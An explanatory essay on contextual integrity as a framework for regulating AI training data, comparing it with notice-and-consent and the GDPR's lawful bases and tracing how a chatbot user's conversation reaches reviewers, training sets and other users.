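# Contextual integrity and informational norms as an alternative to consent-based privacy regulation of AI systems

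## What contextual integrity says and what the law now asks

Contextual integrity is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, people have privacy as long as information about them moves according to the norms of the social setting it came from, and they lose it when the information moves in some other way. For example, patients keep their privacy when they tell a doctor their medical history, even though it is very intimate, but lose it if that history ends up in an advertiser's database.

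Nissenbaum set out the theory in a 2004 law review article and at full length in her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*. She started from people's objections to databases, online tracking and street cameras. The usual accounts of privacy, as secrecy or as control over one's own data, had trouble explaining exactly what had gone wrong.

In the United States, online privacy regulation usually relies on notice-and-consent, which permits a data practice once people have been told about it and have agreed, or at least not refused. In the European Union, an organisation that uses personal data needs a lawful basis, and consent is only one of the six available. A company that builds an AI system can comply with either regime and still send a person's information somewhere that nearly everyone would think wrong. Contextual integrity offers a way to explain why it is wrong. It is harder to settle whether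 it can also serve as a rule for regulating such systems, in place of consent or alongside it.

### The four theses

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) laid out the theory as four theses. Each builds on the one before, so a reader can accept the first without accepting the rest.

The first thesis is that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information, where a flow is the passage of information about a person from one party to another. Nissenbaum chose "flow" because words like "share", "collect" and "disclose" already carry assumptions about who is doing what to whom. The thesis doesn't favor keeping information from flowing, so a service can use personal information without reducing privacy if the flow it needs is appropriate. This differs from the common view of privacy as secrecy, in which every useful service requires giving up some privacy,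 and people talk of "trading" privacy for security or convenience.

The second thesis defines an appropriate flow as one that conforms to the informational norms of its social context, or at least does not contravene them. A social context is a sphere of life such as health care, education or friendship, with its own roles, activities and purposes. It is not a place, so a conversation between two surgeons about football does not become health care because it happens in a hospital. Nissenbaum regards the purposes as the essence of a context, but admits that they are also what people argue about most. For example, everyone agrees that health care should cure disease and relieve pain, but people disagree about whether prevention should come before cure.

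An informational norm is a rule about who may pass what information about whom to whom, and under what conditions. Nissenbaum prefers "norm" to "rule" because many of these rules have no author and no written text. No law stops colleagues from asking each other's salaries, for example, yet most do not ask. Other norms require disclosure. People report their salaries to the tax office, and landlords expect to see a tenant's finances. These flows reveal a good deal, but under this theory they do not violate anyone's privacy because they follow the norms.

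The third thesis is that a complete informational norm has five parameters, and that leaving one out makes the description of a flow ambiguous. The fourth is that norms are open to ethical judgement. An entrenched norm, one established in a context before a new practice arrives, is presumed legitimate, so a flow that breaks it is treated at first as a violation. The flow may still be justified, depending on the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context. Without this thesis, the theory would condemn every beneficial practice that broke an entrenched norm and would provide no grounds for criticizing bad old customs.

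### The five parameters in a doctor's surgery

The five parameters are the data subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the information type, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. For example, when a patient tells her doctor in confidence about a persistent cough, she is both data subject and sender. The doctor is the recipient, symptoms are the information type, and "in confidence" is the transmission principle. Changing any one of the five values gives a different flow.

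| Parameter changed | The new flow | How it sits with the norms |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The patient tells the doctor about her brother's cough. | Normal if the doctor is taking a family history. Otherwise the brother might well object. |
| Sender | A neighbour tells the doctor about the patient's cough. | The doctor learns the same facts, but behind the patient's back. If she had collapsed, it would be a kindness. |
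| Recipient | The patient tells her manager, in confidence, about the cough. | The flow has moved into the workplace, where the listener decides about her job and owes her none of a doctor's duties. |
| Information type | The patient tells the doctor how she votes. | Her vote has no bearing on treatment, and a doctor who asked about it would be overstepping. |
| Transmission principle | The patient tells the doctor on the understanding that the doctor may sell what she says. | The words and the people are the same, but the confidence that patients rely on has gone. |

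Real cases seldom change only one part of an information flow. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) observes that patients accept that a doctor may share their information with a specialist, but would be shocked to learn that the doctor had sold it to a marketing company. In the sale, the doctor becomes the sender, a marketer becomes the recipient, and payment replaces confidentiality as the condition for sharing.

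The scheme is most useful for answering the claim that nothing has changed. A street camera films people whom any passer-by could see, as its defenders may point out, but those people can no longer see who is watching them, so a transmission principle (reciprocity) has disappeared. Similarly, court records are called "public" whether they are kept on paper in a courthouse or posted online, even though who receives them and on what conditions differ greatly.

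There is some dispute about whether five parameters are enough. The computer scientist Anupam Datta, one of Nissenbaum's collaborators, has pressed for a sixth, the recipient's use of the information, because American privacy rules for health and finance refer to use so often. Nissenbaum wrote that she was increasingly persuaded. She worried about company takeovers, in which a buyer can acquire data that it could never have obtained directly. AI training raises the same difficulty without a takeover. When a chatbot company receives a question in order to answer it and later trains a model on that question, the recipient and the information stay the same. With only five parameters, the change in use has to be covered by the transmission principle, under which the user shared the question on the condition that it be used to produce an answer.

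### Consent as one transmission principle among many

Transmission principles are the least familiar of the five parameters, and consent is the easiest example to understand. In the norm "a doctor may pass a patient's records to a researcher if the patient agrees", the patient's consent is the transmission principle, meaning the condition on the flow. Many other conditions can serve as transmission principles, including notice, legal requirement, coercion, reciprocity, confidence, purchase and sale, all of which Nissenbaum lists.

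Contextual integrity objects to consent-based regulation because it treats consent as one possible value of one of five parameters. Agreement alone cannot make a flow appropriate, since the other four parameters may still be wrong. Nissenbaum's example is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data without their consent. A good part of the outrage, however, concerned the firm itself, as a recipient that should not have had the data at all.

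Some flows of information are also appropriate without anyone's agreement. If the patient's cough turns out to be tuberculosis, in most countries her doctor must report it to public health officials even if she objects. Nissenbaum accepts that the purposes of health care can override a patient's wishes in such cases.

Consent is still important under contextual integrity. Where the entrenched norm requires consent, a flow without it violates contextual integrity. Nissenbaum suggests that the designer of an app for use among friends might justifiably make every flow conditional on the data subject's consent. The consent doesn't always have to come from the data subject. A parent may have to give it for a child, and under one American health privacy rule that Nissenbaum quotes, a patient may see her own psychotherapy notes only with her psychiatrist's approval. Similarly, a police search requires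 a judge's warrant.

Consent therefore has a smaller role in contextual integrity, but it still has one. Anyone, including a company, who cites the theory as a reason to stop asking for permission altogether has misread it. In 2011, Nissenbaum even allowed that notice-and-consent might be the best available approach for an interim period, while better supporting institutions developed around it.

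### Notice-and-consent, and Europe's six lawful bases

Notice-and-consent is attractive because many people think of privacy as a right to control information about oneself, and a choice between "accept" and "decline" looks like control. Nissenbaum pointed out in the same essay that it also fits the idea of a free market. Personal information is part of what buyers give in exchange for a service, and informed buyers decide whether the service is worth it. Regulators then have little to do except check that the seller described the terms honestly.

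Her objection, apart from the many ways consent fails in practice, is that the approach is procedural. Under it, a company that notifies people and lets them refuse has respected their privacy, whatever it does next. Contextual integrity has room for procedures, but it rests on substantive norms that allow some flows of information and forbid others.

European law is often lumped together with this approach, mostly because of cookie banners. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader than that. It covers the processing of personal data. Personal data, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), is any information about a living person whom it identifies or could help to identify, and processing is doing practically anything with it, from collecting to erasing. All processing needs at least one of the six lawful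 bases in Article 6, which Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 6* gives in short form:

- Consent: the person has agreed to the use of their data for one or more specific purposes.
- Contract: the organisation needs the data to carry out a contract with the person, or to take steps the person asked for beforehand.
- Legal obligation: the organisation needs the data to comply with a law.
- Vital interests: the use of the data protects a vital interest, such as someone's life.
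- Public task: the organisation needs the data for a task in the public interest or to exercise official authority.
- Legitimate interests: the organisation, or a third party, has a legitimate interest that makes the use necessary, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override it.

An organisation needs only one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR to process personal data. Thomas Helbing's *Legal Bases for Processing (Article 6 GDPR)* cites two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, from 2022 and 2023, to show that the list is exhaustive and that national law cannot add to it. Consent is listed first but has no priority over the others. A guide from the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, says consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Because these requirements are demanding, an organisation that can use another basis often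 has good reason to do so.

Most of these bases look like transmission principles, which are only one of the five parameters. "With consent", "under a contract" and "because the law requires it" are all conditions on which information may pass. Article 6 alone deals much less with the sender, the recipient or the type of information. Other parts of the GDPR fill some of the gap. For instance, they give special protection to data about health or political opinions, and they bar organisations from reusing data for purposes incompatible with the original one. But having a lawful basis is not enough to show that a flow of information is appropriate.

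### How personal data enters a language model

Chatbots run on language models, which are programs that have learned to predict text. Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of text, called training data, through it and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until the predictions improve. Most of the text in the first round of training comes from web scraping, in which automated programs follow links and copy the pages they find. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, adopted its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) in July for public consultation. The guidelines describe four steps, in which the developer chooses sources, extracts the data, removes duplicates and stray code, and then structures and stores what remains. Scraping collects news stories, forum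 posts, personal blogs and public registers, along with the names and life stories they contain. A scraper with loose instructions can spread from a short list of addresses to a large part of the internet, and its owner may then have little idea whose data it has collected.

Later rounds of training turn the raw model into a usable assistant, and some companies include their own users' conversations in this training. Personal data also enters the system when people use it. A user might paste in a letter from a relative, upload a medical report, or connect an email account to an AI agent (a system that acts for the user in other services). The model can work with such a document without learning anything lasting from it, but the document becomes training data if the company keeps it and later trains on it.

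On 4 December 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission disclosed, in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), that several companies had intended to take that last step and train models on data that their agents and similar tools drew from users' private messages. The regulator told them that this would break the GDPR, and they have committed not to do it. The regulator was also concerned about non-users, people whose information reaches an AI system although they never dealt with its provider. For example, someone who emails a friend is unlikely to know that the friend's agent will read the email too.

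Models can memorise and reproduce pieces of their training data, and developers cannot easily remove a person's data once training is over. Regulators have disagreed about whether the weights themselves count as personal data. The Hamburg authority argued in July 2024 that they do not (G'sell, 2025, *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*). The EDPB answered that December that it depends on the model. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the risk of anyone extracting that data is negligible.

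### The lawful basis that AI developers use

Consent is almost unworkable for scraped web pages. A scraper has no relationship with the millions of people whose data it copies, and usually no means of reaching them. The EDPB concludes in its guidelines that consent would "most probably not be an applicable legal basis". It adds that people do not consent to scraping by posting on an open page, and that a site's owner does not consent for them by failing to put up a robots.txt file, the standard notice asking scrapers to keep out. G'sell thinks developers can realistically get consent only when people sign up for a service, and only for the data they will type into it themselves.

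AI developers therefore mostly rely on legitimate interests, which needs no consent. CIPL (2025), a policy centre with corporate backing, argues that it is often the most appropriate ground for AI training. The EDPB describes it as the basis that private developers often use for scraping, and considers the other five legal bases generally less likely to apply. Companies also use it for their own members' data. LinkedIn told the Irish regulator in March 2025 that it meant to train its models on European members' data on this basis. According to LexisNexis (2025), the regulator got LinkedIn to narrow the plan and offer an opt-out, but did not approve the plan.

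The legitimate interests basis has a three-part test. First, the developer must have a legitimate interest, and building a chatbot to assist users can be one. Second, the processing must be necessary for that interest, meaning that no less intrusive method would be equally effective. Third, the developer must apply a balancing test, weighing its interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned, though regulators can check its assessment. Newman (2026), in *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*, reported that an Irish commissioner confirmed this for AI models. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice refused to let Meta use legitimate interests to justify tracking people for behavioural advertising.

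Part of the balancing concerns what a person could reasonably expect to happen to their data, given how it was collected. This is where European law comes closest to informational norms. The EDPB wants developers to consider what kind of site the data came from, how openly the person published it, who the person is, and what relationship, if any, the developer has with them. That list overlaps with several of the five parameters. Under the guidelines, telling people about a practice is not enough to make it something they can reasonably expect.

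Two examples in the EDPB's guidelines show how it assesses reasonable expectations and how its approach differs from Nissenbaum's. In the first, a person uploads material to a freely accessible platform that does not prohibit scraping and warns users that it may happen. The EDPB concludes that this person can reasonably expect developers to scrape the material. In the second, the platform blocks scrapers and states that it does not allow AI development with its users' data, so the person cannot reasonably expect scraping. The outcome follows the platform's policy in both cases. On Nissenbaum's account, the norms come from the social context, including what people are doing on the platform and what it is for. If the operator of a support group for bereaved parents posts a warning about scrapers, the warning does not change the norms for what members share there.

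The balancing test may soon change. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Union's data laws. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that a new Article 88bis would expressly allow developers to process personal data on the basis of legitimate interests when they build and run AI systems. This would give a common but contested practice a firm legal basis. *AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, argues that the law would presume that the company's interest outweighs the individual's, even for decades-old chats and for people who were never customers of any AI company, and that the draft's safeguards repeat existing duties. If noyb is right, the balancing test would lose most of its force for AI, and people's reasonable expectations would count for little. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own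 position in February 2027, and the amendments cannot become law until Parliament and the member states agree.

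## Deciding what consent or another lawful basis can settle

Hardly anyone who studies online privacy thinks consent works well, but people disagree about why it fails. The reason matters because a company can fix some faults and not others. Better privacy notices might help if the problem is that people don't read them, but not if a company can still learn about a person after she refuses. AI developers mostly rely on another lawful basis, legitimate interests, which avoids both problems because the company doesn't ask the person. Instead, the company judges whether its own plans are fair to her.

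### The transparency paradox

In the 2000s, Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor calculated that an average person would need 244 hours, or about six working weeks, to read the privacy policy of every website and app she used in a year. Cofone cites this figure in *The Traditionalist Approach to Privacy*, along with a study in which fewer than 5% of people read the policies at all.

Many critics want to repair the system. They propose short notices modelled on nutrition labels, or an "opt in" where companies now offer an "opt out". Nissenbaum thinks such repairs are futile because of what she calls the transparency paradox. Her argument has three premises:

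1. A person's consent counts only if she understands the details that would affect her decision.
2. A notice that states all of those details is too long and technical for her to understand.
3. A notice short enough to understand leaves some of them out.

If all three hold, no notice can support informed consent except in rare cases. Short notices leave out details such as who a company's partners are, what they have promised and how they will process the data. Her main example was behavioural advertising. She doubted that even most of the website owners who hire advertising networks could explain where the data goes.

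The third premise is the weakest. A detail matters only if it could change the decision, and some people need very few details to decide. Someone who doesn't want any company training on her conversations can refuse after reading one sentence. Chatbot training can also involve fewer parties than advertising, since the same company may collect the conversations and train on them. The *Privacy Policy* (2025) of Mistral AI, the French company behind the chatbot Le Chat, covers training in one table row that most adults could follow. The company trains its models on what users type and the answers they get, on the basis of legitimate interests, unless they opt out.

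The row leaves out whether a future model might repeat something the user typed, which she may care about more than anything else. Mistral may not know. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) argued in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* that companies cannot give proper notice in advance when the value of data lies in uses that nobody has thought of yet. G'sell makes a similar point about European law, which ties consent to each distinct purpose, while the purposes of a general-purpose model keep changing. So the paradox applies to AI training in an altered form. A company can write a short, honest notice, but it is short partly because the company cannot foresee what else may happen to the data.

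People could also use an AI model to read privacy policies, which would deal with their length. Cofone looked at Polisis, a University of Michigan tool that uses AI to turn privacy policies into diagrams, and found that the diagrams did little to clarify what happens to one's data. Today's models are much better at interpreting text, but they can't supply information that a company left out. Cofone also cites evidence that plainer language neither improves people's understanding nor changes their choices.

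Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, accepts most of these criticisms but thinks they undermine only consent, not notice. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces companies' privacy promises, listed notice and choice as separate principles in 2000. Critics tend to treat the two as one because they assume that notice is only useful for preparing someone to make a decision, so when the decision is a sham they lose interest in notice too. Susser would keep notice because data systems are becoming harder to understand, disclosures are one of the few transparency tools already in place, and in 2019 Congress seemed unlikely to pass the stronger rules that the critics wanted.

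This seems right, and contextual integrity depends on it more than most theories of privacy do, because nobody can compare a flow of information with the norms without knowing who receives what. Regulators, journalists or lawyers may make that comparison, and a long, detailed notice suits them well. The paradox arises only when the same notice also has to inform an ordinary user's decision.

### Why consent works in hospitals

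Patients sign consent forms for operations they barely understand, yet few people conclude that surgery is illegitimate. Nissenbaum raises this as an apparent counterexample to the transparency paradox. She answers that patients sign because they trust the "supporting assurances" around the form: doctors train for years, boards certify them, their peers watch over them, professional codes bind them, and the whole system has an interest in the patient's well-being.

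Barocas and Nissenbaum add that when a treatment or research protocol is unusual or riskier than normal, clinicians must convince expert peers and a review board that the likely benefit justifies it before they ask the patient to consent. Online, the user's consent has been the only check.

If a patient's consent counts even though she doesn't understand the operation, then the paradox's first premise is too strong. Consent can be good enough when the person understands the details, or when somebody trustworthy has already checked them for her. The case against online consent then depends on showing that neither condition holds.

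Europe comes closer to meeting the second condition than Nissenbaum's American examples did in 2011. A company that obtains consent under the GDPR must still limit its purposes, collect no more data than it needs and treat people fairly, and a regulator can punish it if it doesn't. But a company doesn't normally need an independent board to approve a training plan before it asks users to agree to it, and a chatbot company doesn't owe its users the duties a doctor owes a patient.

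Assurances of this kind require somebody to decide which practices are acceptable, and defenders of consent have a good point about how hard that is. Under notice-and-consent, as Susser explains, the FTC only has to check that a company did what its policy promised. This takes few resources, and officials don't have to judge every practice in every setting or revise their judgements whenever the technology changes. The rule is clear, but it lets the company decide which practices to allow. Cofone points out that people don't choose products by their privacy policies, so each company has a reason to write the policy that suits it best.

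American privacy principles originally included substantive requirements as well as procedural ones. Susser traces the principles to a 1973 government report, which ruled out secret databases and required organisations to make sure their records were reliable enough for the intended use. By 2000, the FTC's recommendations for websites had dropped most of the substantive requirements and kept the procedural ones.

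### When other people's consent gives you away

The arguments so far concern people who consent. Barocas and Nissenbaum also consider people who refuse or were never asked. Their example is the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which of its customers were pregnant. A few had effectively told it by using the store's baby shower registry. Target's analysts identified what was distinctive about those women's purchase histories and searched for similar purchases in everyone else's records. The company could then make a good guess about which other customers were pregnant, even though they had told it nothing about a pregnancy.

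Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few who disclose something determine what a company can infer about the rest. Refusing consent also protects people less as those who agree become a more representative sample. This problem is deeper than the transparency paradox because it would remain even if every customer read and understood a perfect notice.

A language model could do the same thing on a larger scale. If enough people discuss their depression with a chatbot and the company trains on those conversations, the model may learn to associate certain ways of writing with depression. The company could then use the model to guess whether someone has depression from their messages to the chatbot, even if that person has opted out of training.

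The argument has a gap, though, because Target could only score women whose shopping records it held. A customer who paid cash and gave no name was safe, and a consent rule strict enough to cover shopping records would have protected the others too. Barocas and Nissenbaum would answer that people don't know what to refuse because they cannot tell which harmless-looking data will support which inferences. That answer is persuasive about consent given when a company collects data.

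It is less persuasive about consent at the moment the company makes the guess. In Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, the EDPB (2024) counts statistically inferred information about a person as personal data even if it is inaccurate. A company therefore needs a lawful basis for inferring it, and a legislator could require that basis to be consent. Target would then have had to ask each customer whether it could estimate her chances of being pregnant.

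Even that rule would let the women in the registry make a decision that affects everybody else. Susser lists among the standard criticisms of consent that the interest at stake is often social, so the decision shouldn't be left to individuals at all. People who never used the service are in an even weaker position, since no one has asked them anything.

### Paying to keep a conversation out of training

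In early 2025 Mistral introduced paid tiers for Le Chat. According to Data Phoenix's *Mistral revamped its AI assistant Le Chat*, Pro subscribers could opt out of having their data used for training, and Mistral excluded Team customers' data by default. A lawyer, Jérémy Roche, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection regulator. According to Jason Deegan's *Mistral AI faces lawsuit over personal data breach*, Roche argued that free users could not opt out and Pro subscribers could do so for $15 a month, although the GDPR entitles people to exercise their rights free of charge. Mistral replied that it had always let users opt out. Its November 2025 policy lets users object to training through a setting, and excludes Team, Enterprise and paying API customers by default.

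Roche's complaint concerned the right to object, which applies when a company relies on legitimate interests. A company could instead ask for consent on the same terms, so that users either subscribe or agree to training. In *Giving yourself away for training?*, Amaxopoulou asks whether such consent would be valid, starting from European regulators' conclusions about advertising.

The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) covers large online platforms that make users choose between behavioural advertising and a fee. The Board concluded that platforms offering only those two options will not, in most cases, obtain valid consent, because consent must be freely given. Someone who refuses and doesn't pay loses the service, and the loss is serious if her friends or professional contacts are all on it. The Board advised platforms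 to consider also offering a free version without behavioural advertising, and warned against turning data protection into a feature that people have to pay for.

Some of this reasoning applies poorly to chatbots. A social network is hard to leave because other people are on it, whereas a dissatisfied chatbot user can quickly switch to a competitor. But the case against charging is stronger for chatbots in another respect. Advertising pays for the free version of a social network, so a platform that gives it up loses revenue immediately. A chatbot company that excludes objecting users' conversations from training loses some material, but it has other sources.

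*Pay or Consent Models in Europe* considers whether one rule should cover all online services or whether the rule should vary with the imbalance of power. Contextual integrity would support varying it with the kind of information and what people expect of the recipient. A doctor who charged patients extra for not selling their records would be breaking a norm whatever the price, even if patients could easily go to another doctor.

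A user who doesn't mind her data being used for training might object that the deal is her own business. She gets a good chatbot for free, and a regulator who forbids the deal is overruling her for the sake of people with different preferences. This is probably the best argument for consent in general. Privacy preferences vary by person and setting, and as Cofone explains, letting each person decide was meant to avoid paternalism. Surveys also suggest that users value being asked.

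Barocas and Nissenbaum would also keep consent, but they want society to decide first which choices a company may legitimately offer people. Under such a rule, the user could still donate her conversations, but the company couldn't charge her neighbour for keeping his private.

The advertising opinion also weakens the claim that consent gives regulators a clear line to enforce. To decide whether consent is free, they now have to make substantive judgements about the company's market position, how hard the service is to leave, how much people rely on it and whether the fee is low enough to give people a real choice.

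### The three steps of legitimate interests

Large technology companies often don't ask for consent. Olivato (2024), in *Opt-out or consent?*, describes a tendency in their terms of service to obtain training data through opt-outs instead. In Europe, companies that do this usually cite legitimate interests.

The EDPB finished its general guidance on legitimate interests, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on 10 November 2026. Under the guidelines, companies should treat this basis as neither a last resort nor the easy option, and should document their assessment before they start using the data. Opinion 28/2024 applies the same test to AI models and soon had practical effects. G'sell notes that Meta then announced that it would train on European adults' public posts, a plan it had suspended in June 2024 after the Irish regulator objected.

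A chatbot company might want to train its next model on two years of conversations, many of them with people asking what to do about their debts.

The company first has to name its interest. The EDPB accepts an interest only if it is lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative. A company that only hoped the conversations would be useful one day would fail this test, but a serious developer should pass it easily.

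Next, the company has to show that it needs the conversations. Training on them must achieve the purpose, and the company may not use personal data if a model built without it would work as well. The amount it uses must also be proportionate. The debt conversations might meet these requirements if the chatbot gives poor advice on debt and artificial conversations don't improve it. Even then, the company would struggle to explain why it needed people's names and account numbers.

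The balancing comes last. The EDPB interprets users' interests and rights broadly to include their finances, their private life, control over their data, free expression and protection from discrimination. Any benefit to users from the processing counts in the company's favour. The company must also consider how many people are affected, whether any are children, and whether it will combine the data with other datasets. The EDPB says the use of financial data may have a serious impact, so the debt conversations should weigh heavily.

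Much then depends on what users could reasonably expect. As with scraping, a line in the privacy policy is not enough to establish this. The EDPB also wants regulators to consider the nature of the service, its privacy settings, the possible further uses of the model and, for data from the web, whether people know their data is online. Once a model is in use, regulators may also ask whether the company uses the data only to serve that user or to change the product for everyone. People who tell a chatbot about their debts expect it to use the details in its reply, but they may not expect the company to use them to improve its answers to strangers. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice doubted that Meta's interest in "product improvement" could override the interests of users who could not reasonably expect such large-scale processing, especially if the user was a child.

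A company that would fail the balancing test can add safeguards beyond those the law already requires and try again. The EDPB's examples include replacing real names with fake ones, leaving a gap between collecting the data and training on it to give people time to act, and offering an unconditional opt-out from the start. That opt-out goes further than the ordinary right to object, which requires a person to give grounds relating to her own situation and lets the company refuse if it has compelling reasons.

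The opinion has two large gaps. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, notes that the regulators did not address special categories of data, which include health data, or whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. Both issues often arise with chatbots. If a user describes her symptoms to get an answer and the company then trains a model on them, it is using health data for a new purpose.

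### What the balancing test leaves out

Suppose the company strips out the names, announces the training prominently and gives everyone a month to opt out. A regulator could fairly conclude that the remaining risk to each user is small and that the company's interest prevails.

A contextual critic would still ask what debt advice is for. People in debt have to describe their situation fully, including the parts they are ashamed of, and a good adviser keeps what they say confidential so that they will. If people come to believe that chatbots pass on what users tell them, some will leave things out and get worse advice. This harm would extend to people who haven't asked for advice yet and whose data isn't in the training set. The three steps don't require the company to look for it.

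The EDPB warns that indiscriminate data collection may make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves, but it treats this as a risk to individuals' freedom of expression. Under contextual integrity, the damage to the activity itself would also count.

The balancing test is also uneven. A company may count third parties' interests alongside its own, but weighs them only against the interests of the people whose data it uses. *Legitimate Interests for Data in AI Training* (2025), from the policy centre CIPL, asks regulators for guidance on documenting the benefits of AI training to society. The test can therefore count those benefits, but it has no obvious place for harms to society.

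A regulator worried about the future of debt advice could probably take it into account under the test, because the EDPB tells regulators to consider the specific circumstances and further consequences of the processing, and the GDPR separately requires fairness. A defender of the test could therefore argue that it is already flexible enough. But the company carries out the assessment, and it can easily skip an optional question.

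A more serious reply is that balancing compares interests that particular people have, while the purpose of a social context is open to dispute. Someone has to say what debt advice is for before anyone can judge what damages it, and lenders and borrowers may well disagree. In *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), the think tank CERRE welcomes the EU's proposed AI amendment to the GDPR for the legal certainty it would bring, but the amendment does not attempt to define these purposes.

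### The industry's case for less consent

Companies also criticise consent, often in the same terms as Nissenbaum. *The Limitations of Consent as a Legal Basis for Data Processing* (2024), from the policy centre CIPL, argues that consent doesn't work at scale, overburdens individuals and can harm third parties, for example when a security rule effectively requires fraudsters' consent to detect them. CIPL's 2025 paper on AI training, written after discussions with data protection officers from leading companies, adds that people may not understand training well enough to give informed consent, that employees and students may not be free to refuse, and that a company that has obtained consent may stop bothering with safeguards.

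The two sides disagree about what should replace consent. Nissenbaum wants substantive rules about who may collect and share what, and these could forbid a flow that users have agreed to. CIPL wants companies to rely more on legitimate interests and contracts. It criticises the Court of Justice for holding that Meta could rely on its contract with users only for processing that was "objectively indispensable" to the service. In the 2025 paper, CIPL asks regulators to endorse safeguards that "tilt the balance in favour of organisations".

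CIPL worries that refusals leave gaps in the training data and make models biased or unreliable, and that may well be true. But if most people refuse a company's request for a certain kind of information, that is some evidence that the flow breaks a norm. If the company switches to a lawful basis that doesn't require it to ask, it loses that evidence even if the flow still breaks the norm. CIPL also holds that an existing relationship with a customer does not limit a company's ability to rely on legitimate interests when it reuses her data for AI training. Under contextual integrity, the company would first have to justify that change of use.

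CIPL's approach keeps some safeguards. Under legitimate interests, the company has to assess the risks, which is better than leaving that to a user who would need 244 hours to do the reading. People keep a right to object, and CIPL accepts that sensitive data needs a further legal ground. For many routine uses, this is surely better than another pop-up. But the company that profits from the training also writes the assessment, so the protection depends on the regulator's willingness to check it.

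Esteves and Verborgh (2025), in *Lifting the Cage of Consent*, reject consent for another reason, which is that personal data does not flow well enough. Data from a fitness bracelet, for instance, could save a life if it reached a doctor in time. They would replace one-off consent with long-term relationships of trust, which people would set up and maintain with the help of software. Like Nissenbaum, they deny that more secrecy is always better. But they model these relationships mainly as agreements between one person and one provider, and such an agreement would not have helped Target's other customers.

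## Describing where the data goes

A woman tells a general-purpose chatbot that she has been depressed since the spring and that her brother has started drinking again. She asks how to raise it with him. The chatbot's provider wants to train its next model on the conversation.

Anyone judging that plan first needs to know where the information goes. The table below shows this for five flows. It assumes that the woman has a free account with default settings and that the provider uses the terms OpenAI applied to ChatGPT users in the United States in late 2026.

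| Flow | Data subject | Sender | Recipient | Information type | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to provider | The woman and her brother | The woman | The provider | Her depression, his drinking | In return for an answer, under the provider's terms |
| Provider to human reviewers | Both of them, without her username | The provider | Contractors who rate the chatbot's replies | The whole conversation, sometimes with a summary of her earlier ones | In confidence, unless she has opted out |
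| Provider to training set | Both of them, with some identifying details removed | The provider | The provider's model developers, or perhaps the model | The text of the conversation | Unless she opted out before writing it |
| Model to other users | Usually nobody in particular, occasionally the woman or her brother | The provider, through the model | Anyone who uses the model | Mostly general patterns, occasionally pieces of the text | On request, with no condition that she set |
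| Provider to advertiser | Large groups of users | The provider | Companies that buy ads | Total views and clicks | As part of a paid advertising service |

Many people would expect the advertiser's row to contain more than it does, and the reviewers' row to contain less.

### What "improve our services" covers

Providers rarely describe their practices this way. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists "To improve and develop our Services and conduct research" among the company's purposes, and adds further down that improving can include training the company's models. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* words that purpose the same way.

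An assessor who tries to fill in a row of the table from "we use your data to improve our services" can identify a sender and a very vague information type, but no recipient. The word "use" does not even indicate that the data moves. The sentence could describe data going to reviewers, into the training set, or into answers that other people later receive. Under the US policy, it also covers sharing with third parties, since OpenAI may give them de-identified data to help improve its services. OpenAI also uses data it receives from advertisers to "measure and improve" its services, including ads.

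People can easily interpret a description differently when it leaves parameters out. Nissenbaum reports that two large vignette studies she ran with Kirsten Martin supported this point. Someone who objects to "improving services" and someone who doesn't mind it may agree about privacy but have different recipients in mind.

OpenAI gives more detail on a help page about its consumer services. The page lists four reasons OpenAI's staff and outside service providers may look at conversations: to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters and improve the models. It also mentions sending portions of content to outside firms for annotation (labelling or rating). But OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), where a curious user would probably look first, covers training and the opt-out without mentioning human readers.

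The help page also includes a request that people not enter sensitive information they wouldn't want anyone to review. The woman could follow that request only by leaving out what she came to ask about.

### The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

In September, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. He had seen leaked internal documents and some of the conversations. The contractors were teaching the chatbot to flatter users less and to stop talking as if it were human. They could read whole conversations but not usernames. OpenAI said it tried to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details could still get through.

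Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reported that reviewers could also see a summary of the user's "memories", the notes ChatGPT keeps from earlier chats, above the conversation. The summary sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for and where in the world they might live. OpenAI had warned that its filter for personal information can miss uncommon identifiers and can remove too little when it has little context. Hiding a user's username therefore protects her less if the conversation includes identifying details, such as the name of the pub where her brother drinks.

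OpenAI had already been open about training on conversations, but the recipient in the reviewers' row was a surprise. That row has the same data subjects and sender as the training row, and much the same information. A single opt-out covers both flows, so a user who doesn't opt out because she is comfortable with software processing her words also allows a stranger to read them.

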